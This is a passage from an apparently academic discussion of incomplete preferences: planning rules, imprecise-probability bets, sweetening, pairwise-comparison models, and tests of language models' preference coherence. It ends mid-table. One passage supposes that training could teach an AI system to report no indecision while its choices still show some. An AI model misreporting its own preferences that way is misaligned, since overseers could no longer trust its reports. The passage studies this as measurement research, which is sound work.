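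Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, has the agent choose between whole plans. On the tree with two swaps, it works as follows.

1. **List the plans.** The assistant can keep A, swap A for B and stop, or swap A for B and then B for A−.
2. **Remove unacceptable plans.** The plan that ends in A− is worse than keeping A, so the assistant removes it. It cannot rank the other two plans, so both remain.
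3. **Follow one of the remaining plans.** The assistant may keep A. If it swaps A for B instead, it goes on to the second choice.
4. **Check later choices against earlier ones.** When it has B, both B and A− are acceptable if it considers only what is still available. But A− was worse than a plan the assistant had at the start, so the rule excludes it and the assistant keeps B.

The second step uses Strong Maximality, a rule from Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). The agent removes every option worse than another, and then any option it ranks exactly equal to one it has removed. The extra removal makes a difference only when preferences are not transitive. Suppose an agent prefers x to y and is indifferent between y and z, but cannot rank x against z. It removes y, and then z.

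The final step is needed because incomplete preferences violate Sen's beta. A− is acceptable when B is the only alternative, but not when A is also available.

Petersen proves that the rule keeps an agent from following dominated plans under conditions that depend on how it plans:

- **Naive planning.** At each step, the agent picks the best plan from there on and does not ask whether it will stick to it. The result holds under certainty. It also holds under uncertainty if the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
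- **Sophisticated planning.** The agent first predicts its later choices and then works backwards. The result holds under certainty and uncertainty, without that restriction on probabilities. Strong Maximality alone would not guarantee it.
- **Resolute planning.** The agent picks a plan at the start and carries it out. It avoids dominated plans by construction.

The preferences must stay the same over time and be Suzumura consistent, which means that no cycle of options, each at least as good as the next, contains a strict preference. They do not have to be transitive.

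### Whether planning completes the preferences

After swapping A for B, an assistant with Petersen's rule refuses A−, just as it would if it preferred B to A−. As it keeps choosing, it will turn down more options, and each one it turns down may restrict what it can accept later, so its behavior might eventually match a complete ranking. Thornley accepts that the Caprice Rule could have this effect on an agent that meets a wide enough range of options, though it might take a very long time or never happen.

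Petersen calls the effect trammelling and denies that it occurs when the agent foresees its choices. A section written with Eric Chen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that does not mean it preferred hay. It picked one of two acceptable plans and is carrying it out.

The argument does not cover choices that the agent failed to foresee. Petersen proves that trammelling never happens in these cases if the new choices involve only options the agent already knew about, but new options can cause it. Suppose the assistant expects a single choice between A and B. It picks B and then discovers that it can swap B for A−. To avoid ending up with something worse than A, it has to keep B, although it does not prefer B to A−.

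Suppose the options fall into classes, and the agent can rank any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. Petersen proves that the agent always remains free to choose among the best options of each class, so at least as many options stay open as there are classes. The proof assumes transitive preferences and leaves out chance events.

The division into classes is a demanding condition. A treatment that adds 25 years at 70 percent quality is better than both A and B on both utilities. It would have to be in the same class as both, which is impossible because the assistant cannot rank A against B. The limit therefore does not apply to the assistant once its menu includes such a treatment. It applies to agents that never compare options across categories, however good or bad the options are.

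Wentworth objected that Petersen's argument about foreseen choices changes the meaning of trammelling. On this view, the agent completes its preferences when it picks a plan at the start, and from then on behaves as if they were complete. It makes no difference that other plans were also acceptable.

Wentworth seems to be right about a single run. If the agent also avoids plans that a random mixture of others would beat, then some weighted average of its utilities makes its plan the best one, so one utility function can explain everything it does. This is no longer true over many runs. If the agent starts afresh each time, it may pick either option from {A, B} and either from {A+, B} on different runs, but it will always pick A+ over A, and no single ranking fits that pattern. Petersen's argument is enough to determine what the agent's preferences are, but anyone who needs the agent to stay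 neutral throughout one deployment has to know what it will do after it has picked a plan.

### Two bets that guarantee a gain

Petersen's theorems assume that the agent has one probability for each event. In *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that an agent with imprecise probabilities can miss a sure gain.

An agent cares only about money and thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is somewhere between 10 and 80 percent. It will receive offers of two bets, one immediately after the other. The first loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it does not. The second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it does not. The agent knows all this in advance, and its beliefs about the weather will not change between the offers.

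The bet against rain has a positive expected value if the chance of rain is below 60 percent, and the bet on rain does if the chance is above 40 percent. The agent's range of probabilities for rain extends below 40 percent and above 60 percent. Under maximality or E-admissibility, it may therefore refuse either bet when considering that bet alone. It may then refuse both in sequence, even though accepting both would have earned it $5 whatever the weather.

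If the agent compares whole plans instead, it sees the mistake.

| Plan | Rain | No rain | Best if the chance of rain is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the bet against rain | −$10 | $15 | Below 40 percent |
| Both bets | $5 | $5 | Between 40 and 60 percent |
| Only the bet on rain | $15 | −$10 | Above 60 percent |
| Neither bet | $0 | $0 | Never |

Refusing both is worse than accepting both in either state, so maximality and E-admissibility both rule it out as a plan.

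Elga's stated main premise is that a perfectly rational agent will accept at least one of the bets. Levi denies this, holding that an agent may rely on different permissible probabilities at different times. But many defenders of imprecise probabilities could accept the premise and say that an agent that refuses the bet against rain should plan to accept the bet on rain. Elga has to rule out this response to conclude that probabilities must be precise.

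The argument against planning concerns Sally, who also has a wide range of probabilities for rain and cares only about money. In one situation, she refuses the bet against rain and is then offered the bet on rain. In another, she is offered only the bet on rain. When she considers that bet, her beliefs and her possible gains and losses are the same in both situations. Elga concludes that rationality must require the same of her in both. If she may refuse the bet when it is the only one offered, she may also refuse it after refusing the other.

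The argument depends on this step, which relies on the same idea as Gustafsson's Decision-Tree Separability. Someone who thinks an agent may consider the options it has turned down can accept that refusing both bets is irrational and still keep imprecise probabilities. Elga replies that if Sally does not mind breaking a plan, it is mysterious why breaking it should count against her. One answer is that following the plan lets her avoid losing $5 without ever choosing something she considers worse.

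Elga considers two other solutions. In the first, the agent's range narrows when it acts, so refusing the bet against rain raises its lowest probability of rain to 60 percent. But then putting on a raincoat could make someone more confident that it will rain, although they have learned nothing about the weather. In the second, the agent uses the midpoint of its range, here 45 percent. It would then accept both bets, but there would be little reason to have a range.

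Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that Gamma-maximin escapes the argument if the agent uses foresight. An agent that has refused the bet against rain would also refuse the bet on rain, because the lowest expected value of the bet on rain is −$7.50. An agent that has accepted the bet against rain would accept the bet on rain, which turns a possible loss into a sure $5. Foreseeing this, the agent accepts both. But Elga notes that the rule sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

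Foresight alone does not help an agent that uses maximality or E-admissibility. Whether it accepts or declines the bet against rain, it still regards the bet on rain as optional. It needs to choose between plans and keep to the one it picked.

### A hidden sweetener

Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, raises a problem that arises in a single choice. An agent can improve its prospects, but it knows that it will not prefer the outcome it gets to the one it would otherwise have had. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, present the problem as a choice between two gambles on a fair coin. One of the possible outcomes, B+, adds 15.5 years of life at 90 percent quality.

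| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Expected u₁ | Expected u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | A | B | 13.75 | 10.98 |
| Sweetened | B+ | A+ | 14.33 | 11.42 |

Stochastic dominance and statewise maximality conflict here. Under stochastic dominance, the assistant should prefer the sweetened gamble because it gives the same chances of better outcomes, with half a chance of A+ instead of A and half a chance of B+ instead of B. Under statewise maximality, the assistant compares the gambles separately for heads and tails. It does not prefer B+ to A if the coin lands heads, or A+ to B if the coin lands tails, so it need not prefer the sweetened gamble.

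A coherent assistant with u₁ and u₂ has to prefer it, because it has higher expected utility on both. But someone who favours statewise maximality could object that this argument relies on expected utilities. Francis and Gustafsson therefore argue for the preference without assuming them.

They introduce a third gamble, which pays B on heads and A on tails. The sweetened gamble is better than this one however the coin lands. If the assistant is indifferent between the third gamble and the plain one, by transitivity it must prefer the sweetened gamble to the plain one. The argument therefore depends on whether it matters which side pays A and which pays B.

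To show that it does not matter, Francis and Gustafsson use an outcome C that is worse than both A and B in every respect, such as drinking poison. They assume that when one outcome is at least as good as another in every respect, the agent does not care which outcome occurs in which of two equally likely states. Both A and B are easy to compare with C, so the assumption applies to both pairs. They then consider four gambles on three equally likely states.

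| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A | B | C |
| G₂ | C | B | A |
| G₃ | B | C | A |
| G₄ | B | A | C |

Each gamble differs from the next only by swapping C with A or B. By the sure-thing principle, an agent comparing two gambles can ignore any state where they have the same outcome, so it is indifferent between each gamble and the next. By transitivity, it is indifferent between G₁ and G₄. Both give C in state 3, so the agent can ignore that state too. It must therefore be indifferent between getting A in state 1 and B in state 2, and getting the reverse, although it cannot rank A against B.

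The argument depends mainly on the assumption about swaps. This assumption resembles stochastic dominance, but it applies only to outcomes that the agent can compare in every respect, so the worry about incomparability does not arise. Rejecting it would mean caring whether heads or tails brings the poison, even when the chance is the same. This seems harder to accept than the conclusion that the assistant should take the sweetener.

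Supporters of statewise maximality can argue that an assistant that knew how the coin landed would not prefer the sweetened gamble, whatever the result, so perhaps it need not prefer it before the toss. Francis and Gustafsson reply with a choice between two gambles, one that pays A+ on heads and A on tails and one that pays the reverse. Before the toss, an agent should be indifferent between them, even though it knows that it would not be indifferent if it knew the result. An agent therefore cannot always adopt an attitude just because it knows it would have that attitude if it were better informed.

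Refusing the sweetener also has a drawback. Doody (2019), in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, argues that if an agent has incomplete preferences, any plausible theory that says the agent should not disprefer an option that never does worse will violate transitivity. Doody considers the money pump against intransitive preferences more serious than the one against incomplete preferences.

*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) uses a related case to argue that the ranking must be complete. Suppose lives a and b are incomparable, and a+ is slightly better than a. In one lottery, a coin decides which of two people gets a and which gets b. In a second, both get a+ on heads and both get b on tails. The second lottery gives each person better prospects, yet none of its outcomes is better than any outcome of the first. This conflicts with negative dominance, the principle that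 one lottery is better than another only if at least one of its outcomes is better than at least one of the other's.

Francis and Gustafsson reject negative dominance. They compare a job that pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday to an even gamble between two others, one paying $100,000 with 55 days and one paying $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values money and holidays at constant rates would prefer the certain job, even if they could not rank it against either of the other two jobs.

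A coherent agent can violate negative dominance in the same way. The assistant prefers a coin toss between A and B to the compromise treatment M, because the toss is better on both utilities, but it prefers neither A nor B to M. Someone who accepts negative dominance must give up either the assistant's incomplete preferences or the use of expected utility to compare gambles.

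## How forced pairwise answers distort incomplete preferences

An agent that cannot rank two treatments can still choose sensibly between plans. But its inability to rank them is hard to detect, because researchers often ask forced questions, which accept only "A" or "B".

### From a preference to a recorded answer

Suppose a researcher asks the assistant whether it would recommend A+ or B. The assistant accepts both, so something other than its preferences has to settle the answer, such as chance, the wording of the question, or a habit of naming the first option. If the assistant says "B", the researcher records "B over A+", just as if it had preferred B.

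People often choose differently when they face the same options many times, even if they get no feedback to learn from, as Agranov and Ortoleva note in *Stochastic choice and preferences*. Researchers therefore summarise repeated answers as a rate, such as choosing B over A+ in 50 percent of trials. An agent could produce this rate because it is indifferent, cannot rank the options, or makes mistakes. The most common statistical models assume that each option has an exact score and attribute the variation to noise.

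### One score for each option

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed the first of these models in 1927, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published another in 1952. In both, option i has a score θᵢ. Each time the agent compares two options, it adds independent random noise to each score and picks the option with the higher total. The chance of picking i over j then depends only on the gap between their scores:

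P(i over j) = F(θᵢ − θⱼ).

F never decreases, and it equals one half when the scores are equal. In Thurstone's model, the noise is normally distributed, so F is the cumulative normal curve. In the Bradley–Terry model, F(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), so an option wins 73 percent of the time if its score is 1 higher and 88 percent if it is 2 higher.

Both models imply **strong stochastic transitivity**. If i beats j at least half the time, and j beats k at least half the time, then i must beat k at least as often as the larger of those two rates:

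P(i over k) ≥ max{P(i over j), P(j over k)}.

The first two rates imply θᵢ ≥ θⱼ ≥ θₖ. The gap between i and k is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is at least as large as either. Since F never decreases, the rate for i and k is also at least as large as either of the first two rates.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) show in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* that strong stochastic transitivity follows for every F of this kind, but that choice rates can satisfy it even when no model with one score per option can reproduce them. In their example, a buyer picks whichever car is much more fuel-efficient, and otherwise usually picks the more comfortable one. Car 1 beats car 2 in 6 of 8 comparisons, and car 3 beats car 4 in 5 of 8. If each car had one score, the gap between cars 1 and 2 would therefore be larger than the gap between cars 3 and 4. Adding the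 gap between cars 2 and 3 to both shows that car 1 should beat car 3 at least as often as car 2 beats car 4. But car 1 beats car 3 in 7 of 8 comparisons, while car 2 always beats car 4. The rates still satisfy strong stochastic transitivity.

Two weaker conditions are moderate stochastic transitivity, which requires i to beat k at no less than the *smaller* of the two rates, and weak stochastic transitivity, which requires only that i beat k at least half the time. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) arranges the models in a hierarchy, with the one-score models as the most restrictive.

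### Coherent preferences that fail the condition

Suppose the assistant always picks the option it prefers, and picks at random when it has no preference.

| Question | Preference | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|
| A+ or A | A+ | A+ in 100% of trials |
| A or B | None | A in 50% of trials |
| A+ or B | None | A+ in 50% of trials |

The assistant always chooses A+ over A and chooses A over B half the time, so strong stochastic transitivity requires it to always choose A+ over B. It does so only half the time. But its preferences are coherent, and it never picks an unacceptable option. Its choice rates also satisfy moderate and weak stochastic transitivity.

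A Bradley–Terry model can still assign scores to these answers. If the researcher asks each question equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.76 for A+, 0 for B and −0.76 for A. With these scores, A+ should beat A 82 percent of the time and B 68 percent of the time, and B should beat A 68 percent of the time. These predictions understate the assistant's one clear preference and add two that the assistant does not have. Collecting more answers would not correct them, because the rates would stay the same.

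The scores also don't measure how much better A+ is than A. If A+ added 24 years instead of 21, the assistant still could not rank it against B, so neither the rates nor the fitted scores would change. This is a problem for developers who treat such scores as measures of value when they train AI systems.

The one-score models fail here because they assume that the noise in one option's score is independent of the noise in another's. A and A+ both offer more years than B at lower quality, so whatever makes A look better than B on a given day is likely to make A+ look better too. If A and A+ always had the same noise, A+ would beat A every time, even though each beat B only about half the time.

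Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, write that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This is true under their definition, which requires independent noise with the same distribution for every option. Economists often use "random utility model" more broadly, to include models with shared noise and models of agents whose whole ranking varies between occasions.

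An agent of the latter kind can give the same answers as the assistant, for example if it uses the first utility half the time and the second the other half.

| Ranking used | A+ or A | A or B | A+ or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+, A, B | A+ | A | A+ |
| B, A+, A | A+ | B | B |
| Even mixture | A+ in 100% | A in 50% | A+ in 50% |

This agent can rank every pair on each occasion, whereas the assistant has the same incomplete preferences throughout. Offering all three options at once does not distinguish the agent from the assistant, because both would pick A+ half the time and B the other half.

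Records of individual sessions might distinguish the two agents. An agent that keeps the same ranking for a whole session picks A+ over B in exactly those sessions where it picks A over B. The assistant makes each random pick independently, so in a quarter of sessions it picks A over B and B over A+, which forms a cycle with its preference for A+ over A. But if the other agent can change its ranking between questions, the two agents' sessions look the same.

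Psychologists use the mixture model to test whether someone's preferences are transitive at each moment, even if they change over time. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applies it to people with damage to part of the frontal lobe. Their choices varied more but were still consistent with a mixture of transitive rankings.

### Three orderings and a cycle

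A mixture of orderings can also produce an apparent cycle. Suppose an agent has three orderings of the options a, b and c, and uses each equally often.

| Ordering, best to worst | a or b | b or c | c or a |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | a | b | a |
| b, c, a | b | b | c |
| c, a, b | a | c | c |
| Majority | a, by two thirds | b, by two thirds | c, by two thirds |
| Unanimous preference | None | None | None |

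An observer who reports the majority answer to each question concludes that the agent prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. This cycle violates even weak stochastic transitivity. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same problem in voting in 1785, where each ordering belongs to a different voter.

An observer who reports a preference only if all three orderings agree finds no two options comparable, so there is no cycle. Unanimity can never create a cycle, because if every ordering ranks x above y and y above z, every ordering also ranks x above z. An agent that accepts whatever is best on at least one of these orderings is coherent, and accepts all three options when offered them together. The cycle appears only because the first observer treats a two-thirds majority as a preference. Chawla and colleagues propose that a mixture of orderings explains cycles in language models' answers.

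Mixtures of orderings cannot explain every cycle. Any single ordering agrees with one or two of the statements "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a", because agreeing with all three or with none would form a cycle. In a mixture, the three rates must therefore add up to between 1 and 2. According to *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation*, if there are at most five options and every set of three meets this condition, some mixture of orderings fits all the pairwise rates. The strongest cycle of equal rates that a mixture can produce has rates of two thirds, which add up to exactly 2. Rates of 70 percent would add up to 2.1, so no mixture would fit them.

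Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* that this condition neither implies weak stochastic transitivity nor follows from it. The three orderings satisfy the mixture condition but not weak stochastic transitivity. Conversely, suppose a beats b 90 percent of the time, b beats c 90 percent of the time and a beats c 60 percent of the time. These rates satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2, so no mixture fits them.

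Neither condition tests coherence directly. An agent that answers every question by tossing a coin passes both, because all its rates are 50 percent. A coherent agent can fail both if it has no preference between some options and its picks are biased. Suppose the assistant picks A over B 60 percent of the time, B over A+ 60 percent of the time, and A+ over A every time. These rates form a cycle and add up to 2.2. The bias may arise because the researcher more often lists A before B and B before A+. The assistant is still coherent, because the bias affects only choices where both options are acceptable.

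Other statistical models drop these restrictions. For example, *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) presents a model that can fit cyclic rates. Such a model can describe the assistant's answers more accurately, but a good fit would not show whether those answers came from incomplete preferences or from a mixture of rankings.

### Which explanations repeated answers can separate

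The table shows what five explanations predict for the same three treatments. Under random picking, "split" means each option is chosen about half the time.

| Explanation | A or B | A+ or B | A+ or A | All three | What pairs cannot separate it from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are exactly equal | Split | A+ every time | A+ every time | A+ every time | None of the others, once A+ is included |
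| A and B are incomparable, with random picks | Split | Still split | A+ every time | A+ or B | **A mixture of orderings** |
| Nearly equal scores with independent noise | Nearly split | Slightly more often A+ | Slightly more often A+ | Any of the three | **Being unable to rank any of the three** |
| An even mixture of A+, A, B and B, A+, A | Split | Still split | A+ every time | A+ or B | **Incomparability with random picks** |
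| A true cycle: A+ over A, A over B, B over A+ | A every time | B every time | A+ every time | Whatever it picks loses to another option in a pair | **Incomparability with a fixed habit of picking** |

If the researcher asks only about A and B, the first four explanations are hard to tell apart. Adding A+ distinguishes exact equality from incomparability, as in the small improvement test. Asking about A+ and A is just as useful because it shows how noisy the answers are. If the agent often picks A over A+, noise could also explain why its other answers vary.

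A true cycle gives the most consistent answers of the five, although it is the only one that involves incoherent preferences. But a coherent assistant could give the same answers if it named the first option whenever it had no preference and were asked "A or B?", "B or A+?" and "A+ or A?" Reversing the options in each question would expose this habit, because the assistant's answers to the first two would change, while an agent with a true cycle would answer as before.

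Having an agent choose from all three options helps most when one of them is a compromise, such as treatment M. If every pair from A, M and B gives an even split, an agent with equal scores and independent noise, or one that uses maximality and picks at random, would choose M from all three a third of the time. A coherent assistant with only the two original utilities, or an agent that switches between them, would never choose M.

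Occasional mistakes make the answers harder to interpret. Ok and Tserenjigmid's method for separating indifference from indecision depends only on whether the agent ever picks each option. If the assistant mistakenly picks A over A+ once in 100 trials and occasionally picks A when offered all three treatments, it sometimes picks every option from every menu. Under this method, its answers are then consistent with indifference among them.

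Ok and Tserenjigmid also define a test that uses more of the information in the rates. The test is whether the agent could have a complete ranking and pick the best options most often, but sometimes try inferior ones. An even split would then mean that two options are equal, so the assistant's two even splits would make B equal to both A and A+. But if it picks A+ over A 99 percent of the time, and also picks A+ more often when all three are available, A+ must be better than A, so no complete ranking fits. The test therefore rules out one kind of noise, but it still cannot separate incomparability from a mixture of orderings.

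### Bounds from aggregate choices

Economists often see only one choice per person. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2021), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, work out what such data can show about how many people have incomplete preferences. They give each option a lower and an upper utility for each person. Someone prefers x to y if the lower utility of x is above the upper utility of y, and cannot compare them if the two ranges overlap. Beresteanu and Rigotti make no assumption about how people choose between incomparable options.

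Suppose 60 percent of people choose x and 40 percent choose y. Everyone who prefers one option chooses it, but people who cannot rank the two might choose either. The share who prefer x is therefore between 0 and 60 percent, and the share who prefer y is between 0 and 40 percent. From these data alone, the share who cannot rank them could be from 0 to 100 percent.

To narrow this down, Beresteanu and Rigotti use an instrumental variable, which is something that affects people's choices but not their preferences. Their example is the order of names on the ballot in two 2018 elections to the Ohio Supreme Court. The ballot did not show the candidates' parties, and the order varied between precincts. In Lorain County, they estimate that a candidate named Donnelly would get 67.5 percent of the vote when listed first and 64.9 percent when listed second. At most 64.9 percent of these voters can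 have preferred Donnelly, and at most 32.5 percent the other candidate. That leaves at least 2.6 percent who preferred neither. In the other race, the corresponding minimum was 3.3 percent.

Nearly a quarter of the people who turned out left the Donnelly race blank. Beresteanu and Rigotti consider it plausible that none of these people could compare the candidates. If so, more than a quarter of everyone who turned out had incomplete preferences between the two, including some who did vote in the race.

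The smaller figures depend less on how we interpret blank votes, but they still rest on two strong assumptions. Beresteanu and Rigotti assume that nobody is exactly indifferent, although someone who knew nothing about either candidate might be. They also assume that nobody votes for a candidate they consider worse, so a careless voter who ticked the first name would count as unable to rank the candidates. Coming first on the ballot had only a small effect on average across the state, and in some counties it was a disadvantage.

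Under their model, improving an option in the small improvement test can make people choose it less often. Suppose 30 percent of people prefer A, 30 percent prefer B and 40 percent cannot rank them. If everyone in the last group chooses A, it gets 70 percent. Now replace A with A+, which 35 percent prefer to B. If everyone who cannot rank the new pair chooses B, A+ gets only 35 percent. An observer who assumed complete preferences would wrongly conclude that the change had made A worse.

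Lower and upper utilities cannot represent every kind of incomplete preference. The assistant prefers A+ to the original treatment A and B+ to the original treatment B, but cannot rank A+ against B or B+ against A. If a single range of utility described each treatment, A+'s range would lie entirely above A's, and B+'s entirely above B's. Then A+'s range would also have to lie above B's, or B+'s above A's, even though the assistant cannot rank either pair. Beresteanu and Rigotti show that their approach also works for sets of probabilities, where people compare options under one probability at a time, and they expect it to work for sets of utilities. With only two options, the bounds require only that nobody picks an option they consider worse.

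Because this method uses no payoffs, it can also apply to an AI system that has no stake in the outcome. Repeated runs replace voters, and the order of the options replaces the ballot. Suppose a language model picks A+ over B in 70 percent of runs when A+ comes first and in 40 percent when it comes second. At most 40 percent of runs can reflect a preference for A+, and at most 30 percent can reflect a preference for B, so at least 30 percent reflect neither preference.

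This conclusion holds only if the order of the options never overrides a preference. We can test that by asking about A+ and A in both orders. If the system sometimes picks A just because it comes first, some of the 30 percent may come from that bias. Beresteanu and Rigotti show that a weaker conclusion can still hold if the order also affects preferences, as long as it affects choices more.

### Paying people to report a range

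Karni and Vierø describe another approach, which asks people directly how wide their range of indecision is and penalizes them for exaggerating or understating it. Suppose someone thinks a new drug's chance of success is between 40 and 70 percent. A bet pays £10 if the drug works and £2 if it does not.

1. The person reports a lower and an upper threshold for the drug's chance of success.
2. The researcher draws a percentage at random from 0 to 100.
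3. If the number is at or below the lower threshold, the person gets the bet on the drug. If it is at or above the upper threshold, the person gets a lottery with that chance of paying £10, and £2 otherwise.
4. If the number is between the thresholds, the person chooses between the bet and the lottery later, but a small fee reduces every payoff.

If the person reports too narrow a range, such as 50 to 60, a draw of 45 gives them the bet immediately, although they would have liked to decide later. If they report too wide a range, such as 30 to 80, a draw of 35 makes them pay the fee for a delay, although they already prefer the bet. Karni and Vierø prove that if the fee is small enough, reporting 40 and 70 is the only strategy that does at least as well as every alternative whatever happens. Similar procedures measure the range of sure payments that someone cannot rank against a lottery or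 a bet.

The proof assumes that before the later choice, the person will receive a signal, such as new information or just an impulse, and will judge the options by it. Without such a signal, there may be no reason to pay for the delay. Someone who always judges bets by the worst case would report 40 for both thresholds, and someone who keeps the bet unless a lottery is clearly better would report 70 for both. Karni and Vierø see this as a strength, because the procedure does not record indecision in people who have a rule for resolving it. But it means that equal thresholds do not show that someone has a single probability in mind.

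Experiments suggest that many people will pay to avoid an immediate choice. Karni and Vierø cite one by Danan and Ziegelmeyer in which participants could choose a lottery, choose a sure payment, or pay a small penalty to decide later. Most postponed the decision. In another, by Cettolin and Riedl, participants could let a random device choose between a bet and a lottery. About half did so several times but sometimes refused to pay to keep that option, which is consistent with incomplete preferences.

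The procedure guarantees honest answers only if the person wants the money and minds the fee. A researcher can describe the same procedure to a language model and ask for two thresholds, but if the model gains and loses nothing, the theorem gives no reason to trust its answer.

Developers could give a system a stake by using the payoffs as rewards in training, but this might change what they were trying to measure. If no useful signal arrives before the later choice, delay only reduces the reward, so training would favour reporting two equal thresholds. The system could learn to report no indecision even if its other choices still showed some.

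A reported range can still be useful without incentives if researchers compare it with the system's choices. If a system reports thresholds of 40 and 70 percent, it should consistently pick the bet over a lottery with a 30 percent chance and a lottery with an 80 percent chance over the bet. For a lottery with a 55 percent chance, its answer may vary with the order or wording of the question. If its answers vary just as much for lotteries outside the range, the reported range does not describe its choices.

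## Whether language models' forced comparisons fit one ordering

Researchers who measure the preferences of language models usually ask them forced-choice questions and fit one ordering to the answers. If the ordering predicts the answers well, they tend to conclude that the model's preferences are consistent. But incomplete preferences can also produce a good fit, and a poor fit need not mean the model is incoherent.

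### A utility for 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote roughly 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". They asked each question ten times with the outcomes in each order and recorded how often the model picked each outcome. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to 1, so that answers were sampled according to the model's own probabilities.

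Five hundred outcomes form almost 125,000 pairs, so an algorithm selected the pairs that would be most informative. Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a version of Thurstone's model that gives each outcome its own average score μ and its own amount of noise σ:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. They call preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive, so an agent with incomplete preferences cannot be coherent in their sense.

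Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models gave more one-sided answers, which they take as a sign that the models' preferences were becoming more complete. These models' answers also formed fewer cycles, fewer than 1 percent for the largest models, and the fitted scores predicted held-out answers more accurately. They checked two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, with translated and reworded questions, and the scores changed little. They conclude that language models develop value systems as they grow, and that some of these values are alarming. For example, they calculate from the fitted scores that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

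### Whether a good fit rules out incomparability

For some pairs, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It did this when choosing between $3,000 and a car. In both orders, it picked the money when the sum rose to $10,000 and the car when the sum fell to $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that answering "A" in both orders is how the model expresses indifference.

Incomparability would produce the same answers if the model named the first option whenever it found both acceptable. The small improvement test would raise the sum slightly, say to $3,100. If GPT-4o then picked the money in both orders, the original options were probably equal or nearly equal. If it kept answering "A", that would suggest they were incomparable. An increase to $10,000 is too large for this test, just as adding five years to treatment A would have been. The answers show only that any sums GPT-4o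 cannot rank against the car lie between $1,000 and $10,000.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that the fitted scores predicted held-out answers much better when they averaged the answers over both orders of the options, which means that always answering "A" counts as choosing each option 50 percent of the time. Averaging would do the same for incomparable options, so this result doesn't help decide between the two readings.

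The low rate of cycles is better evidence. If a model picks at random between B and each of A and A+, its picks form a cycle a quarter of the time, and the same is true if it picks at random on all three pairs. A cycle rate below 1 percent therefore means that the largest models picked at random on two or more pairs in fewer than 4 percent of the triples. But a model with slightly incomplete preferences could still have a low cycle rate, because it would lack a preference only between close rivals, and three outcomes drawn from such a varied list are rarely close rivals. A model could also settle every hard case by the same compromise between its utilities, such as the sum u₁ + u₂. Its picks would then never form a cycle, even though many of them would not reflect a preference.

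Incomplete preferences can also fit Thurstone's model if the noise differs between outcomes. The model then no longer implies strong stochastic transitivity, the condition that the assistant's answers about A, A+ and B violate. Suppose A and A+ have average scores of 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, while B has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 50. The model predicts that A+ beats A essentially every time and that B splits almost evenly with both. The assistant's answers follow this pattern when it picks at random in comparisons with B. An analyst would find an excellent fit and conclude that the assistant's utility for B is noisy.

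A researcher could expose the problem by adding B+. The assistant always picks A+ over A and B+ over B, but when it compares either version of A with either version of B, it picks each half the time. No set of scores and noise terms can reproduce all of these answers, for much the same reason that a single range of utility for each treatment cannot represent the underlying preferences.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses the equal-noise version to measure "preference coherence", with 12,500 comparisons among 500 items. On its scale, a completely ambivalent model scores 0 and a model that always picks the higher-ranked item scores 1. The assistant would lose points for every pair it cannot rank, even though its preferences are coherent in the sense that a set of utilities can represent them.

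Incomparability would also affect the exchange rates. A model that cannot rank ten lives in one country against one in another might have no preference at eight or fifteen either. It would then have a range of acceptable rates, and the fitted scores would give only one rate within that range. The finding about GPT-4o would still be disturbing if the whole range favoured one nationality, but we would need to know the range to tell whether it did.

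### Ladders of improving outcomes

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, came closer to running a small improvement test. They started with the same outcomes, of which they count 510, and selected those with one property that could get better or worse in steps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder with the original outcome in the middle. An outcome about a recession, for instance, might range from deep to mild. Another model, GPT-5.5, helped check 146 ladders, and the researchers kept the 100 that passed every check. One check required GPT-5.5 to put all seven steps in the intended order.

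They then compared every step with the same 30 statements from outside the ladder. Each comparison had 20 trials, 10 in each order. Each pairing of a ladder with an outside statement gives a curve of seven win rates, for a total of 3,000 curves per model. If a model prefers a moderate recession to some other event, it should also prefer a mild recession to that event, so the win rate should never fall from one step to the next.

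Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5 percent of the curves rose without a reversal. The models picked the better of two steps from the same ladder 97 percent of the time, but their choices reflected those improvements much less reliably when the alternative came from outside the ladder.

Ajayi and colleagues tested six models both with and without reasoning, meaning that the model writes out its thoughts before it answers.

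| Model | Curves without a reversal, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
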